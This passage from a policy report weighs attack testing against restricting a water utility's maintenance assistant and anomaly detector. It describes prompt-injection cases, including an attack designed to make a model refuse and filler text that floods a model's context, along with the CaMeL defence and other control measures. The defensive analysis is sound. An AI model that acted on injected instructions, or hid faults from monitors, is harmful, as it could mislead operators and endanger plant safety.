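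Securin's chief executive wants people to "stop confusing compliance with security", and Bridewell's chief executive makes much the same point. Both companies have a commercial interest in this argument because they sell alternatives to a checklist, but a binding test could well leave a utility worse off if the utility pays for the certificate by postponing a repair it knows it needs.

A fixed list of attacks can also become misleading, as the script in Ukraine shows. Most tests for prompt injection count a refusal as a success for the defender, but that attacker wanted the model to refuse. A similar comment in a bulletin could stop Eastmere's assistant from reading a manual that a technician urgently needs, and an old checklist might record that as a pass.

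ESET describes other variants, including a software package that repeated "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's working space before it reached the malicious code. The sample control also requires correct answers to ordinary questions, so it would catch some of these variants if testers ask those questions while the hostile document is among the files. A control defined by an attack's effect stays useful for longer, but someone still has to think of new ways to cause that effect. Operators can also follow ESET's advice to check further when a model gives no answer.

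Another complaint is that "red teaming" means too many things for anyone to compare results. This was largely true in 2024. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed published exercises and found that they differed in purpose, target, setting and the decisions that followed. It warned that red teaming could become "security theater", which reassures people without making them safer.

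Since then, Gray Swan's repeated competitions and the PIArena platform have given researchers common attacks for comparing models. CEN's draft standard contains criteria for judging technical solutions. These efforts help most with evaluating the model itself. Two utilities with different documents, accounts and approval rules will still get results that are hard to compare. However, a yes-or-no check, such as whether the maintenance system rejects an unapproved isolation order, means the same thing at both.

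### Limiting what a subverted model can do

An operator can also assume that an attacker will eventually control the model's output, and design the rest of the system to limit the harm. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend several such measures. In their example of predictive maintenance, the model has read-only access to plant data. They prefer systems in which the plant sends data out without giving the AI system permanent access, and any transfers to the business network are one-way. They also recommend keeping people involved in critical decisions and being able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

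Each measure leaves different attacks open at Eastmere.

| Limit | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to plant data | A subverted model sending commands to equipment | Silenced alarms and wrong forecasts |
| One-way data flow out of the plant | An intruder using the AI system's connection to enter the plant network | False advice that people carry in themselves |
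| Human approval | Orders that nobody would knowingly accept | Convincing false orders |
| Hard safety limits outside the model | Operation beyond a fixed temperature, pressure or dose | Harm that stays within the limit |
| Manual fallback | A long outage once staff know that something is wrong | Failures that nobody has noticed |

The July attacks provide some evidence for the last measure. The FBI and EPA say that how badly an attack affected a utility depended partly on whether it could switch to manual operation. They give no figures, and the victims lost controllers rather than models, but the benefit should carry over because a technician can turn a valve by hand without the model. The agencies also recommend keeping the physical key on a controller in the "run" position, which blocks changes to its program. This would work equally well against a person and a subverted AI agent.

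Limits also have drawbacks. If data could only flow out of the plant, Eastmere's forecaster would lose its weather feed and the supplier could not update the detector remotely. Eastmere could move the forecaster to the business network and have staff enter its pumping plan by hand. An engineer would have to check each detector update and then carry it into the plant, which would take time but would also remove a permanent connection to the supplier.

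Human approval works best when there is time to think. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that a model in direct control of equipment can cause problems faster than operators notice them, and that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. A written manual procedure that nobody has practised for three years is a weak fallback, so this measure needs testing too.

### CaMeL, a limit built into the agent

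CaMeL builds a limit into the agent itself. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) present it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. If Eastmere's assistant used it, a question about a noisy bearing would go through four steps:

1. One language model sees the technician's question but none of the documents. It writes a short program: search the manuals, extract the advice on bearings, show it to the technician.
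2. A second model reads the passages that the search returns. It can extract information from them but can't call any tools.
3. An ordinary program runs the steps and records where each piece of information came from.
4. Before every tool call, it checks a rule. For example, a supplier's document may never determine which pump an isolation order names.

A document can't change the plan even if the second model fails to recognise an attack and follows every hostile instruction.

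Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. It completed 77% of them with this guarantee in place, while the undefended agent completed 84%, so the guarantee reduced the number of completed tasks by about one in twelve. That is a small loss for a work-order system, but a task is harder to plan in advance when its next step depends on a document's contents, and some of Eastmere's troubleshooting may be like that.

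The guarantee covers only what is in the rules, which someone at Eastmere or its supplier has to write. If technicians have to confirm every second action, they will soon confirm without reading. CaMeL also doesn't check facts, so tests with false documents would still be worth running. Thousands of attempts to trigger an unplanned tool call would add much less than a review of the rules.

### Has mandatory testing worked elsewhere?

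Britain's financial sector has some of the longest experience of threat-led testing. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, launched in 2014, covers important financial firms. The authorities publish summaries of the test findings, which describe weaknesses in fairly basic areas, including access controls, system configuration and the detection of intruders.

This shows that the tests find real problems that the firms' other checks had missed or left in place, but not that tested firms suffer fewer or less damaging attacks. The authorities choose firms for their importance, so untested firms are a poor comparison. Large banks were also spending more on security during the same years anyway, so any improvement might not come from the testing. If similar weaknesses appear year after year, that could mean that testing changes little, or that testers keep finding them because the systems and the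 firms keep changing, and the summaries don't contain enough information to tell which.

The evidence that duties affect budgets is slightly better. In Bridewell's survey, 35% of organisations named regulation as their main reason for security spending, up from 26% in 2025. The survey also found that 93% had had a cyber incident in the past year, which mainly shows how common incidents are. Neither figure separates the effect of a duty to test from that of other duties. MITRE's finding that regulated sectors had made more progress is also a correlation.

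A proper trial would be difficult because attacks on models are rare. If 1% of utilities suffered one each year and testing halved that rate, researchers would need about 4,700 utilities in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year. An authority could instead introduce the duty in stages, choose the first utilities by lot, and send harmless test bulletins to all utilities. Comparing how often these led to an unapproved order in each group would require far fewer utilities, but it would measure resistance to the test rather than to real attackers.

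### Testing or restricting the maintenance assistant

Suppose Eastmere can afford only one change to its assistant next year. It can let the assistant keep opening work orders and pay for two full attack tests, or it can limit the assistant to drafting orders and have an engineer approve each one.

If the assistant drafts 30 orders a day and an engineer spends two minutes reviewing each, the reviews take about 250 hours over 250 working days. This is about 31 days of work, compared with 40 for the outside testers. The two measures therefore take roughly similar amounts of time, and the reviews would take less if Eastmere required approval only for orders that isolate equipment or change chlorine dosing.

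The restriction gives much more protection for the money than testing does. It stops every unapproved order from the day it takes effect, whatever text the attacker uses. Testing helps only once someone acts on the result, and they would probably respond to a bad result by imposing the same restriction. Even a clean result would leave considerable uncertainty about attackers who adapt their methods. The restriction doesn't prevent data leaks like EchoLeak, which still require the separate block on outside links and images.

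Eastmere still has to test the restriction by checking the maintenance system directly and putting a few false drafts in the engineer's queue. Both tests cost little. If the engineer approves most of the false drafts, the restriction protects Eastmere less than calculated.

For a utility with no security staff, the restriction and these two short checks may be enough to secure the assistant. Full attack tests become worthwhile when the utility wants to restore the assistant's permissions, for example because engineers can't review orders at night. Its managers would then be relying on the model to resist attacks and would need to know how well it does so.

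The same reasoning doesn't work for the anomaly detector. It doesn't control any equipment, so Eastmere has no permissions to remove, and the harm comes from missed alarms. Eastmere can add independent protection, such as the temperature switch on each pump, but a switch for every fault the detector covers would make the detector unnecessary. For the remaining faults, such as a slow change in the chlorine dose, Eastmere has to rely on the detector or on regular manual measurements. It can use a concealment test to find out how much an intruder could hide from the detector, and therefore how often staff should take those measurements.
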